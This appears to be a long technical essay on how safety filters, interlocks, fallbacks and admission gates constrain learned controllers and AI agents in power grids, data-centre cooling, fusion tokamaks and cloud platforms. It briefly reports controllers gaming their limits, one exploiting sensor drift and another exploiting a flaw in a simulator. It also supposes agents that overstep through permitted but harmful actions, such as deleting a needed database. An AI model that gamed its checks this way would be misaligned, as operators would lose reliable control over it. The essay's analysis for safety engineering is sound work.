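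*Partial reduction* cuts some demand or output before a complete shutdown becomes necessary. In the five-line example, an automatic system could disconnect 40 MW of customers who had agreed to it in advance. Northeast Ohio had no automatic cuts triggered by low voltage in 2003, and the Task Force's modelling suggests that they could have reduced or prevented the later overloads.

*Delayed reconnection* keeps the recovery from causing a second disturbance. If the 60 data centres that disconnected in 2024 had all returned at once, the grid would have had to supply another 1,500 MW immediately. Reconnecting one every two minutes would take about two hours and add about 25 MW at a time. NERC recommends that grid operators agree on such rates with large customers in advance.

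### Falling back on people

People can rarely stop a cascade once it has started. The Task Force says they cannot stop one at all, and operators had less than 90 seconds to act during the Iberian collapse. People can be more useful beforehand, when there is time to cut demand, and afterwards, when equipment needs restarting.

Many automated plants also rely on staff to run them by hand if the automation fails. Suppose a water utility has 12 pumping stations, and each needs one person on site at all times for manual operation. With 12-hour shifts, the utility needs 24 people a day. If each person works four days a week, it needs 42 trained people to sustain this. A utility that normally controls its stations from one room might employ far fewer.

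Overtime could hide this shortage for a day or two, so an afternoon drill would not reveal it. Before operators count manual control as the fallback for an AI controller, they should test it for as long as repairs might take. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026 after roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that US policy on AI security should make the ability to keep operating through disruption a central aim.

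### An agent that reboots live processes

Automated defences against intruders can also interrupt a plant. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend a simulated industrial network that controls two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one of three supervisory computers, one of the two tank processes, or everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its passwords and network address, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt operations.

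The agent learned to keep the total cost low, using costs that the researchers had chosen:

| Event in a 30-second period | Cost |
|---|---|
| Resetting a supervisory computer | 2 |
| Resetting a tank process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |
| Leaving a tank process under an intruder's influence | 10 |

These numbers put only a small penalty on unnecessary resets. If $p$ is the probability that an intruder has corrupted a process, the expected penalty for leaving it alone for one period is $10p$. For comparison, Le and Stadler used a simple strategy that resets the process when this exceeds the reset penalty of 3, which means when $p$ is above 30%. It may therefore reboot a process that is probably healthy. Missing an attack for five minutes carries a penalty of 100, as much as about 33 unnecessary resets.

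Thirty-three restarts might damage a real plant. The model also gives a reset the same cost whatever the process is doing. Interrupting a water tank may do little harm, but interrupting the cooling of a chemical reactor could do more damage than the intruder. At a cost of 30, a reset would not be worthwhile within a single period even if the agent were certain of an attack. Le and Stadler say their work does not yet consider operational safety.

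On the replica network, the best agent performed nearly as well as one that could see everything the intruder did. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent's estimates depend on a model of the attacker's behavior. An intruder who behaved differently might go unnoticed or cause resets in the wrong place. An interlock could limit the harm from both kinds of error by blocking any reset of a process that cannot safely stop at that moment.

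### Provoking a protection

A reckless agent can do harm by triggering protections as well as by defeating them. Suppose an AI agent restoring a faulted power line tries to reconnect it three times within a minute. Each attempt may be permitted, but together they could switch every nearby data centre with a dip counter to backup power. Similarly, a maintenance agent scanning a plant's network for a missing device could produce traffic that resembles an intrusion, and the defending agent might reboot a healthy process in response.

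The no-bypass condition does not prevent this, because the agent has sent every command through the safety layer and the damage comes from protections working as designed. A command check can help if it also predicts which trips a command might set off and how those trips would affect the rest of the system. Engineers building one for a grid would need the trip settings of equipment that other companies own.

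## Constraint layers on learned controllers of cooling plants

A cooling plant is an easier setting for a learned controller than a power grid, because temperatures change over minutes and a rule-based program can usually take over. It is also one of the few kinds of plant where learned controllers have run real equipment and designers have published the limits they placed on the controllers. Many of these controllers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that field uses of the method outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented.

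### Google's system of 2018

Google's autonomous cooling system had eight safety mechanisms. Two acted before a command reached the plant: the AI's confidence test and a pair of constraint checks, one in the cloud and one on site. The other six handled problems during operation. Google monitored the plant continuously, and if a constraint was violated, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The older rules remained available as a backup, the cloud software stayed in constant contact with the plant, and human operators could override the AI at any time.

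Gamble and Gao expected to widen the system's deliberately narrow operating range as the technology matured, which would have increased the savings but reduced the safety margin. They reported that the system improved energy use per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months, compared with the plants' own past performance. They did not state in their blog post how often any of the eight mechanisms had to act. Google's earlier claim of a 40% reduction, made for the version that only advised operators, had already drawn criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

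The survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it found no public primary source that rules out *predictive control*, in which a program predicts the effect of each option and picks the best. There is some evidence that the system does use reinforcement learning, since Luo and colleagues, many of them at Google or DeepMind, use that term for their own method and describe its core as similar to the data-centre system. But their controller predicts only 15 minutes ahead, so the two categories are close here. The safety layer works the same way in either case.

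### How Luo's controller chose an action

Luo and colleagues' controller chose 12 settings every five minutes. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million combinations. The program removed those that broke a rule about commands, which left roughly 100,000 candidates.

Ten neural networks then predicted the effects of each candidate. They had the same design but different random starting weights, and each saw the training data in a different order. Each network predicted the plant's energy use and 24 sensor values that had limits, such as the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The controller kept a candidate only if, for every limit $u$,

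$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. Luo and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. (For a minimum, such as a lowest flow rate, the signs are reversed.)

Suppose the water must stay at or below 7 °C. The table shows three invented candidates.

| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Standard deviation | Temperature plus margin | Result |
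|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 kW | 6.9 °C | 0.3 °C | 7.2 °C | Rejected |
| B | 410 kW | 6.6 °C | 0.2 °C | 6.8 °C | Chosen |
| C | 430 kW | 6.2 °C | 0.1 °C | 6.3 °C | Permitted, but uses more energy |

Candidate A is rejected, although its average prediction is within the limit, because the networks' predictions for it vary too much. The controller also added a margin for uncertainty to the energy predictions. In 5% of cycles it instead favoured promising actions with uncertain energy use, to learn from them, but these also had to pass the temperature test. The building's control system then ran its own safety checks and could alter the command before passing it to the equipment.

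A margin of one standard deviation is small. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, an action exactly on the edge would break the limit about one time in six. The search probably makes this worse. Among 100,000 candidates, some will have temperature predictions that are too low by chance. Because warmer water saves energy, the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use among those that pass the constraint is more likely than most to have this error.

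The margin also measures only how much the networks disagree. If all ten have learned the same mistake, $\sigma$ is small and the margin almost disappears. Luo and colleagues encountered a mistake of this kind early on. The old rule-based program had nearly always issued the same commands in the same conditions, so networks trained on its records learned to predict the future from the plant's state alone. Their average error was low, but in the same state they predicted the same outcome for a dangerous command as for a safe one.

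The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They collected a few dozen such expectations, and a model's combined score on them became the main test of whether to deploy it. They also cut the inputs from 176 to 50 and trained only on data from the AI's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old program. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes building some expectations into the model from the start, such as that a greater heat load never lowers the predicted cooling power.

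### Guaranteed and predicted constraints

Luo's system could guarantee that it met the 59 constraints on commands, because it could compare its commands with the limits before sending them. It could only predict whether it would meet the 24 constraints on sensor readings, because the plant, the weather and the people in the building also affected the readings. The facility managers accepted a small number of violations of the sensor constraints.

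Constraints that rely on predictions are harder to enforce when an action's effects last longer. A change in water flow takes about five minutes, and the networks could predict that well enough. But a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller had to know that the others would be enough for the next two hours. The number of chillers running was the decision most likely to leave the building short of cooling, and the researchers wrote rules for it by hand instead of leaving it to the networks. They also did not let the AI control the order in which the chillers ran, because the effects of that choice lasted for weeks.

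Some individual limits were complicated. One capped a temperature at a value that moved between two points as another measurement changed, plus 3 degrees, up to an overall maximum. The facility manager could later change several terms in this formula.

Nobody had needed to write down the plant's limits so precisely before, and the first list contained mistakes. In some cycles the controller found no permitted action, and the researchers had to trace which rules conflicted. At other times the old program took an action that the AI's rules prohibited. The researchers then relaxed the rules with Trane, the company that supplied the building's control system. This was reasonable when experienced operators already considered the action safe, but the AI's designers were also asking for looser limits partly because the tighter ones increased energy use. A plant that often makes such changes should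 have someone with no stake in the energy savings approve them.

The old program also broke some of the sensor limits, about as often as the AI did, in part because the limits were too tight. This makes a count of violations hard to interpret. If the trusted controller regularly crosses a limit without harm, the limit reflects a preference more than a danger, and a controller that never crosses it may still be unsafe in a way the limits don't cover.

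Some errors were in the sensor data used to check the limits. The team found that some sensors were stuck, some gave readings that jumped, and some used different units from the constraints. A limit of 45, meant in degrees Fahrenheit, would never stop a controller that reads the temperature in Celsius.

Because of sensor drift, the sensors inside the chillers at times read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the shared pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The AI learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, so that the main sensor read exactly 45 °F. This saved energy safely as long as the main sensor was right. If the main sensor had read 2 °F too low, the AI would have supplied water 2 °F above the limit.

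### The two trials

Luo and colleagues tested the controller for three months at each site. The AI and the old program ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Trane had tuned the old program beforehand, so savings in a typical building might be larger than the 9% and 13% measured in the trials.

The AI could run the plant only after an operator turned a switch. Control went back to the old program automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch the AI off by hand.

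The trials are weaker evidence about safety than about energy. The researchers excluded data from the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other. A safety assessment would need those hours, since a change of controller is a likely time for problems. The trials also took place between the warm and cool seasons. The AI saved the least energy when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was already near its maximum. Those conditions also leave the least spare cooling if a prediction is wrong.

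### Heat penalties instead of limits

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a controller that set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. They trained it by *offline* learning, which uses only past records and never experiments on the plant. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other.

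This controller had no filter to reject actions that would make the room too hot. Instead, the researchers subtracted penalties from its reward during training. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the penalty was proportional to

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,T - 25}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and 25 °C is the limit. If $T$ is in degrees Celsius, the expression equals 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 27 °C. It rises smoothly, with no jump at 25 °C. The reward also included a penalty for the cube of each fan's speed, so slowing a fan by 10% reduced that penalty by 27%. A controller trained on the sum can in principle accept some overheating in exchange for enough energy.

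The penalty weights determine how much violation of its limits the controller will accept. Zhan and colleagues chose weights that made every term about the same average size in the past data, so the weights reflected the plant's history rather than the damage overheating would do. On a small test system with 22 servers, they tried multiplying the weight on cold-aisle heat by five and by ten. Energy use changed little, and the temperature stayed within the limit in every six-hour test, so the choice of weights may not have been critical there. Two other learning methods saved energy on the test system but exceeded the temperature limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not be enough to ensure safety in some special conditions.

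The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) gives a reason to prefer a filter. It reports that a controller that first imitated existing operation, and had its actions corrected before use, had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties, and still saved substantial power.

In the production system, the controller wrote its commands directly to the cooling units. Zhan and colleagues describe no automatic backup controller. The main protection was probably the gradual rollout. The data centre's operator first let the AI control only four of the 11 units in a room, then six, and eventually all 11. Until the last stage, the remaining units stayed under conventional feedback control and could make up for some of the AI's mistakes.

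The system also smoothed its commands by averaging the latest one with the previous four. This prevented sudden changes but slowed the response to emergencies. If the AI had been running a fan at 50% and then commanded 100%, the fan would have run at 60% at first and reached full speed only 20 minutes later.

### What 2,000 hours without a violation show

Zhan and colleagues ran their controller for more than 2,000 hours and reported energy savings of 14% to 21% with no violations. Suppose a violation has the same small probability $p$ in every hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is then about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

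$$p < \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{2000} = 0.0015$$

or 1.5 violations per 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A room with violations at that rate would have about 13 a year.

| True rate of violations | Chance of 2,000 hours without one |
|---|---|
| One a week | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| One a month | 6% |
| One a year | 80% |
| One in ten years | 98% |

The trial is good evidence that the controller does not overheat the room every week, but it can hardly distinguish one violation a year from one in ten years. Showing that the rate is below one a year would take about 26,000 hours without a violation, or three years in one room.

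Even this calculation favors the AI, because the 2,000 hours include periods when it controlled only some of the units. In the main comparison, the AI controlled every unit for 24 hours in one room and about 55 in the other. Based on those 79 hours alone, the upper bound is 38 violations per 1,000 hours, or nearly one a day.

The hours were not independent either, because temperature and server load carry over from one hour to the next, and the two rooms ran under AI control during the same week in September. More important, a controller might overheat the room only in a rare situation, such as a loss of chilled water on a hot day. If that never happened during the trial, the 2,000 hours of data don't show how the controller would handle it. Engineers would have to create the situation on a test system or in simulation.

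Conventional control also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C in a two-week run in one of the rooms, so the absence of violations does not show that the AI was safer than the controller it replaced. The recorded temperatures are more informative than the number of violations because they show how close each controller came to the limit.

### Checking actions in a digital twin

A *digital twin* is a simulation that engineers keep matched to a real plant with live measurements. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a learned controller's actions before they reach the equipment. The work was partly motivated by distrust among data-centre operators, and it cites industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

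In each cycle, DCVerse updates the twin and collects proposed actions from several learned controllers. It simulates each action and, like a safety filter, replaces any that would break a limit with the nearest safe one. It then selects the best action, which a human expert can approve, change or reject. If the system made one decision every five minutes, an expert reviewing every decision would see 288 a day, and people tend to check less carefully as the number of requests grows.

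The best controller used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept the servers' air within its temperature and humidity limits throughout. But Zhang, Yan and colleagues measured both results in their twin of a real data centre, not in the data centre itself. Their savings are not directly comparable with those from the earlier systems.

| System | What the saving refers to | Compared with | Reported saving |
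|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Energy per unit of cooling in several data centres | Past performance | About 30% |
| Luo and colleagues | Energy used by the chiller plant | A tuned rule-based program on alternate days | 9% and 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Energy used by air-cooling units, relative to the servers' | Conventional control at similar server loads | 14% to 21% |
| DCVerse | Energy used by the whole cooling system, in simulation | Standard rules in the same simulation | 4.09% |

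The air-cooling units in Zhan's first room, for example, used about 25 kW, while its servers used 555 kW. A 20% saving on the cooling units was about 5 kW.

The twin matched the real plant closely on average, with errors of 1.86% for total cooling power and 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water. The six quantities with published errors do not include the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, the two quantities the limits apply to. The comparison also used past data, so it shows little about the twin's accuracy in conditions that only a new controller would create.

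DCVerse also trains its controllers in the twin that later checks them. If the twin overestimates how well a fan cools, a controller can learn to depend on that error, and the check will share it, which is a common-cause failure. Zhao and colleagues' agents exploited a similar flaw in their simulated plant. A second model built by other people from other data, or a plain temperature limit at the cooling units, would be a more independent check.

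### New systems in 2026

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller that runs on a small computer in the building it heats and cools. It has a safety envelope built into its structure and learns from the building's data every night. A proven bound limits how much any single corrupt reading can affect its forecasts. This helps against an isolated false value, but drift is a different problem because it shifts every reading.

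In July 2026, NTT Data and the air-conditioning company Daikin were due to begin a trial of AI that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the companies intend to sell the system.

Researchers are also testing language models as cooling controllers, so far in simulation. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) trained controllers by reinforcement learning on a digital twin of the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They then trained a language model to imitate those controllers and explain its actions. The explanations are meant to help operators trust the system, but the model can give a convincing explanation for a bad command.

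Another way to guarantee a constraint is to build it into the neural network, as one of their reinforcement-learning controllers does. The valve openings in each cabinet must add up to 100%, and the network's last stage can only produce numbers that do. A language model normally writes its commands as text, and its structure doesn't keep the numbers within range, so a separate program has to check them before they reach the valves.

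## Constraint layers on learned control of fusion plasmas

A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel in which magnetic coils hold a *plasma*, an electrically charged gas hotter than the core of the Sun, away from the walls. The controller has to adjust the voltages on the coils thousands of times a second, as DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* explains. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes it unstable, so a small movement up or down grows exponentially. In one of DeepMind's experiments the growth rate was about 1,400 per second. Without control, a displacement of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in

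$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{1400} \approx 0.0033 \text{ seconds}$$

or 3.3 milliseconds. A cooling plant's operators have minutes to notice a problem, but nobody can react this quickly.

A *disruption* is a sudden loss of the plasma that releases intense heat, subjects the machine to large electromagnetic forces and can drive a beam of very fast *runaway electrons* into the wall. The danger grows with machine size. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will be able to carry a plasma current of 15 million amperes, about 100 times the current in DeepMind's experiments. *The JOREK non-linear extended MHD code and applications to large-scale instabilities* (2020) describes disruptions in ITER as intolerable without mitigation, except at modest currents and energies.

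### A policy trained in simulation

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), a neural network controlled the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. It read 92 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils every 0.1 milliseconds. The network had trained entirely in a simulator and ran on TCV without further adjustment. It produced several plasma shapes and once held two separate plasmas in the vessel.

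During training, the simulated run ended with a large penalty if the policy exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. The researchers also penalised other conditions they wanted to avoid, such as TCV's power supplies sticking at zero output, which could happen when a coil's current changed direction. The policy learned to use higher voltages at those moments, which it could not have learned from a fixed minimum and maximum.

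These penalties no longer applied once the policy was running on TCV. The network had learned to avoid excessive coil currents, but unlike Luo's cooling controller, it did not check each command against a limit.

A conventional controller formed the plasma and held its position and current, then handed over to the learned policy at a preset time, which was 87 milliseconds into the discharge in one experiment. Unlike a Simplex switch, the handover did not depend on a test of whether the plasma was recoverable. Other systems ran the heating beams and power supplies, and the researchers fixed the policy's targets before each discharge. They do not describe TCV's own hardware limits. They warn that the policy is not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate them.

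In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to bring two features of the magnetic field close together. The policy succeeded, but the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The average position error was 0.27 centimetres in simulation and 1.74 centimetres on the TCV tokamak.

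In a simpler task, a stricter reward cut the error in the plasma's shape from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres in simulation. On the real machine, the policy trained with that reward had a larger error than the other policy, 0.86 centimetres against 0.70. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. TCV evidently survived the disruption, because it ran later discharges for the same study.

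### Keeping predicted risk below a threshold

In a *tearing instability*, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets energy escape and often leads to a disruption. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network on past experiments to predict this instability 25 milliseconds ahead. It gives a risk score $T$ between 0 and 1. They then used the predictor to train a controller for DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States, with the reward

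$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is a measure of plasma pressure and $k$ is the chosen risk threshold. With $k = 0.5$, a plasma with a pressure of 2.3 earns 2.3 at a predicted risk of 0.49 but −0.01 at 0.51. The controller therefore learns to put the threshold first and pressure second.

The controller chose only the total power of the heating beams and the *triangularity* of the plasma (how strongly its cross-section resembles a letter D), each within a fixed range. DIII-D's ordinary control system converted these choices into coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams. It also enforced separate limits, including one on how hard the beams could spin the plasma.

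| Controller | Risk threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | None | Instability at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | None | Stable |
| Learned | 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| Learned | 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| Learned | 0.7 | Lasted as long, but at a predicted risk of about 0.7 |

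The most cautious learned controller failed because of a safety limit. Engineers had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma from dropping into a state that holds heat less well, but they had left this minimum out of the training. The predictor detected the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the controller's command to reduce the power had no effect because the power was already at the minimum. A limit added after training can block the command a controller relies on to stay safe. Oh and colleagues' proof about filters does not cover limits added this way.

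Another discharge under the learned controller disrupted after an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. There were too few discharges to estimate how often the method fails. Seo and colleagues report that the estimated risk stayed below the threshold in their best run, but the estimate came from the same predictor used to train the controller, so the plasma's survival is better evidence.

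### Command checks at DIII-D

DIII-D now has a common framework for learned controllers, called PACMAN. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes five experiments that used it and mentions four others. PACMAN first checks the measurements, rejecting, for example, data that are too old or temperatures that are not above zero. If an essential measurement fails, the controller that needs it sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN passes on neither and informs the operators. It then clamps the remaining commands, including those for beam power, gas valve voltages and the angles of the mirrors that aim microwaves at the plasma. Simpler programs below it have their own limits and can reject a request.

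A clamp would easily have made up for the missing check in DeepMind's network. Withholding a command is a weaker protection because, as Rothstein and colleagues point out, doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a future version could start a planned shutdown of the plasma instead.

One of the controllers responds in stages, which limits the disruption from a false alarm. When the predicted chance of a tearing instability passes 10%, it redirects one microwave source to stabilise the plasma, and at 20% it redirects a second.

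PACMAN runs too slowly for the vertical instability, which can develop in less than a millisecond. Researchers are starting to apply learned control to this problem too, as in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026). A safety layer for such a controller would have to act on the same timescale.

### ITER's separate protection system

ITER divides its controls into three layers. The plasma control system runs the experiment, the interlock system protects the machine, and the safety system protects people and handles nuclear hazards. The interlocks use slow industrial controllers for equipment such as cooling, and faster programmable chips where a quick response is needed. The interlocks also include hardwired circuits, which, according to ITER's web page on its control systems, connect directly to sensors and actuators and coordinate the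 rapid discharge of the superconducting coils.

An interlock could stop every faulty pulse at once, but an immediate stop puts large mechanical and thermal loads on the machine. Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection*, describe a system that gives the plasma control system time to stop the pulse more gently. Each fault has a deadline for every protective action it may require. The interlock system keeps 32 countdowns, one for each action, and updates them every half millisecond. If a new fault arrives with deadline $d$ while a countdown stands at $c$, the rule is

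$$c \leftarrow \min(c, d)$$

The table shows one countdown with three invented faults.

| Time in the pulse | Fault | Its deadline | Countdown before | Countdown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | Cooling pump | 60 s | Not running | 60 s |
| 120 s | Coil power supply | 10 s | 40 s | 10 s |
| 125 s | Second cooling pump | 30 s | 5 s | 5 s |

The interlock system acts at 130 seconds, whatever the plasma control system has achieved by then. It may switch off the heating, discharge the coils through resistors or trigger disruption mitigation. A later fault can bring the deadline forward, but nothing can postpone it, because the stop commands stay latched until the pulse ends.

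A learned controller in charge of the plasma could therefore use the time before a deadline well or badly, but it could not extend it. This limit depends on who can edit the deadlines. They are stored in a table of 42 stop codes by 32 actions, which is small enough for people to review. Engineers have to coordinate the table with the plan for each pulse, and software that designs pulses should not have permission to change it. Karkinsky and colleagues have built and tested a prototype, but the procedures for setting the deadlines still have to be developed.

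*Disruption mitigation* is the last resort. ITER plans to fire shattered frozen pellets into the plasma. Smaller machines often inject a large amount of gas, which makes the plasma radiate its energy in all directions instead of depositing it in one place. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) describes a disruption predictor connected to such a gas injector. The predictor sends its trigger signal to the central control system, so a fault there might disable both ordinary control and mitigation.

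Disruptions reduce operating time even when they are successfully mitigated, according to the *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023), which calls them the largest threat to ITER's research programme. A controller that often pushed the plasma to its limits could waste much of the programme's operating time without damaging anything.

### Stopping a plasma safely

The gentler way to stop is a *ramp-down*, in which the controller gradually reduces the plasma current and the energy in the plasma. The magnetic energy associated with the current is

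$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} L I^2$$

where $I$ is the current and $L$, the inductance, depends on the shape of the plasma and how the current is distributed. If $L$ stays the same, halving the current removes three quarters of this energy. Even an unfinished ramp-down therefore makes a later disruption less harmful.

But the ramp-down can itself cause a disruption, because the changing plasma often approaches several stability limits at once. It is a poor fallback if the controller starts it too late or follows the wrong path. In Simplex terms, the plasma must still be in the ramp-down's recoverable region when the switch happens.

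*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) describes a way to choose the ramp-down path. The researchers trained a model to predict how TCV's plasma behaves during ramp-downs, then used reinforcement learning to design paths that would probably avoid the limits even if the model was somewhat wrong. In experiments, these paths left less current and energy when the plasma ended, and the improvements were statistically significant. One path, planned in advance from the model's predictions, also worked at a plasma current 20% above the baseline.

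Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, propose a library of ramp-down paths, learned before the pulse, for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. They argue that people can understand and verify a library offline more easily than a policy that chooses its actions live. A control system would still have to recognise which stored path suited the plasma at that moment. Their SPARC tests were all in simulation.

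### Google DeepMind and SPARC

Google DeepMind and CFS announced a partnership in October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) lists three areas of work: a fast plasma simulator, a search for pulses that produce the most fusion energy, and learned real-time control. One aim is to sweep the plasma's exhaust heat along the wall so that no part overheats. Antipov reported in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд* (October 2026) that a digital twin of SPARC would learn from every pulse.

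Google DeepMind says that its system will look for settings within SPARC's operating limits and could keep a wider margin from them. It does not name an interlock, a fallback controller or a rule for taking control away from the AI. SPARC may well have all of these, but outsiders cannot yet assess them. SPARC also has no record of operating at full performance, since *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) still described its main demonstration as a future event.

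The published work at DIII-D and ITER describes the checks as well as the controllers, which makes it more useful to engineers in other fields. For SPARC, the most informative disclosures would be which limits the learned controller trains with, which limits are enforced by separate equipment, and what happens when the two conflict.

### Why fusion suits containment

Engineers have reliable equations for how the coils move and shape a plasma, so they can train a controller in simulation and calculate many of its limits. Other processes, such as tearing, are harder to predict. Calculating tearing stability from the physics takes too long for real-time control, so Seo and colleagues needed a learned predictor.

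Short pulses also help. A TCV discharge lasts one or two seconds, starts from a state that a conventional controller has prepared, and leaves time to study the measurements before the next attempt. At 10,000 commands a second, a controller issues 20,000 commands in a two-second discharge. At the same rate, it would issue 30 million during ITER's longest planned pulse of 3,000 seconds, with no break for review. A commercial power station would presumably have to run for even longer.

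The no-bypass condition was also easy to meet for DeepMind's network, which could output only 19 voltages. It would be harder for an AI agent that writes control code.

Damage from a plasma control failure usually stays within one machine, unlike a fault on a power grid, so engineers on TCV can tolerate failures and learn from them. They cannot take the same approach on ITER, where Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts facing the plasma. ITER's controllers will have to learn mostly from simulations and smaller tokamaks, and the machine's protection must work before engineers know how well that learning transfers.

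## Whether a safe envelope can be written for digital infrastructure

AI agents now make changes to physical plants and to cloud platforms, where they create servers, edit firewall rules and delete databases. The safety layer on a cloud platform is often an *admission gate*, a program that allows or refuses each request from an agent. Writing the gate's rules is harder than writing limits for a tokamak's coils, because the harm a command does can depend on facts that no computer has recorded.

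### Four conditions for an envelope

Engineers can most easily write a safety envelope for a physical plant that has few important variables, known dynamics and agreed limits, and that changes slowly. Cloud platforms meet these conditions poorly.

Luo's cooling controller used 50 values to represent its plant. A platform with 1,000 services has 999,000 possible one-way dependencies between services, and operators have no direct measurement of most of them. Even where logs record who has used a service, they don't show who will need it later.

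A small change in software can have a very large effect, even though software follows exact rules. If engineers raise a water-temperature setpoint by a tenth of a degree, the water warms slightly, so they can test a few settings and estimate the effect of those in between. But changing one address range in a firewall rule can open a database to the whole internet. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that writes such a rule to fix a connection time-out. The rule is valid, and the agent has permission to write it. A safety filter needs a margin that shrinks as the system approaches danger, and there is no obvious margin between a private database and a public one.

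Speed is a problem too, because an agent can delete a database with one request, whereas a server room takes minutes to overheat. The platform may also change between the check and the command. He and Yu number each successive state of the platform and cancel an approval if the number changes before the agent's request goes through. They number separate parts of the platform independently so that unrelated changes can proceed in parallel. This works only if the parts have no unrecorded dependencies on each other.

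The managers of Luo's buildings could agree on 83 limits for their cooling plants. Cloud operators can agree that an important database must stay online, but they may not know which databases are important, and the people who do know may disagree or may have left the company.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a division of authority for physical systems. Learned models may suggest actions, but a separate program checks each one against hard limits, and a validated physical model determines whether it is safe. Such a model can calculate whether a satellite's orbit will bring it close to another object, but no comparable calculation shows whether anyone still needs a database.

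Digital systems have one advantage over physical plants, because operators can restore data from copies and reverse many changes, whereas a burnt-out compressor has to be repaired or replaced.

### A database marked unused

Suppose an agent that is trying to cut storage costs asks to delete a database labelled "unused". It has permission to do so. No program has queried the database for 30 days, and the backup software reports success every night. The gate has exactly the same evidence in each of these cases:

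| Does a quarterly tax report use the database? | Does the backup work? | Result of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The company saves money |
| Yes | Yes | The report fails, and staff restore the data |
| No | No | No harm, unless someone later needs the old records |
| Yes | No | The company permanently loses data it needs |

Checking more of the log would help, but 30 days is too short, because if the report runs every 90 days, a 30-day log won't include it two times out of three. A short undo period doesn't help much either. If the log shows no query in the past 30 days, the next report is due within the next 60, so the chance that it runs during a 48-hour undo period is 2 in 60, or about 3%.

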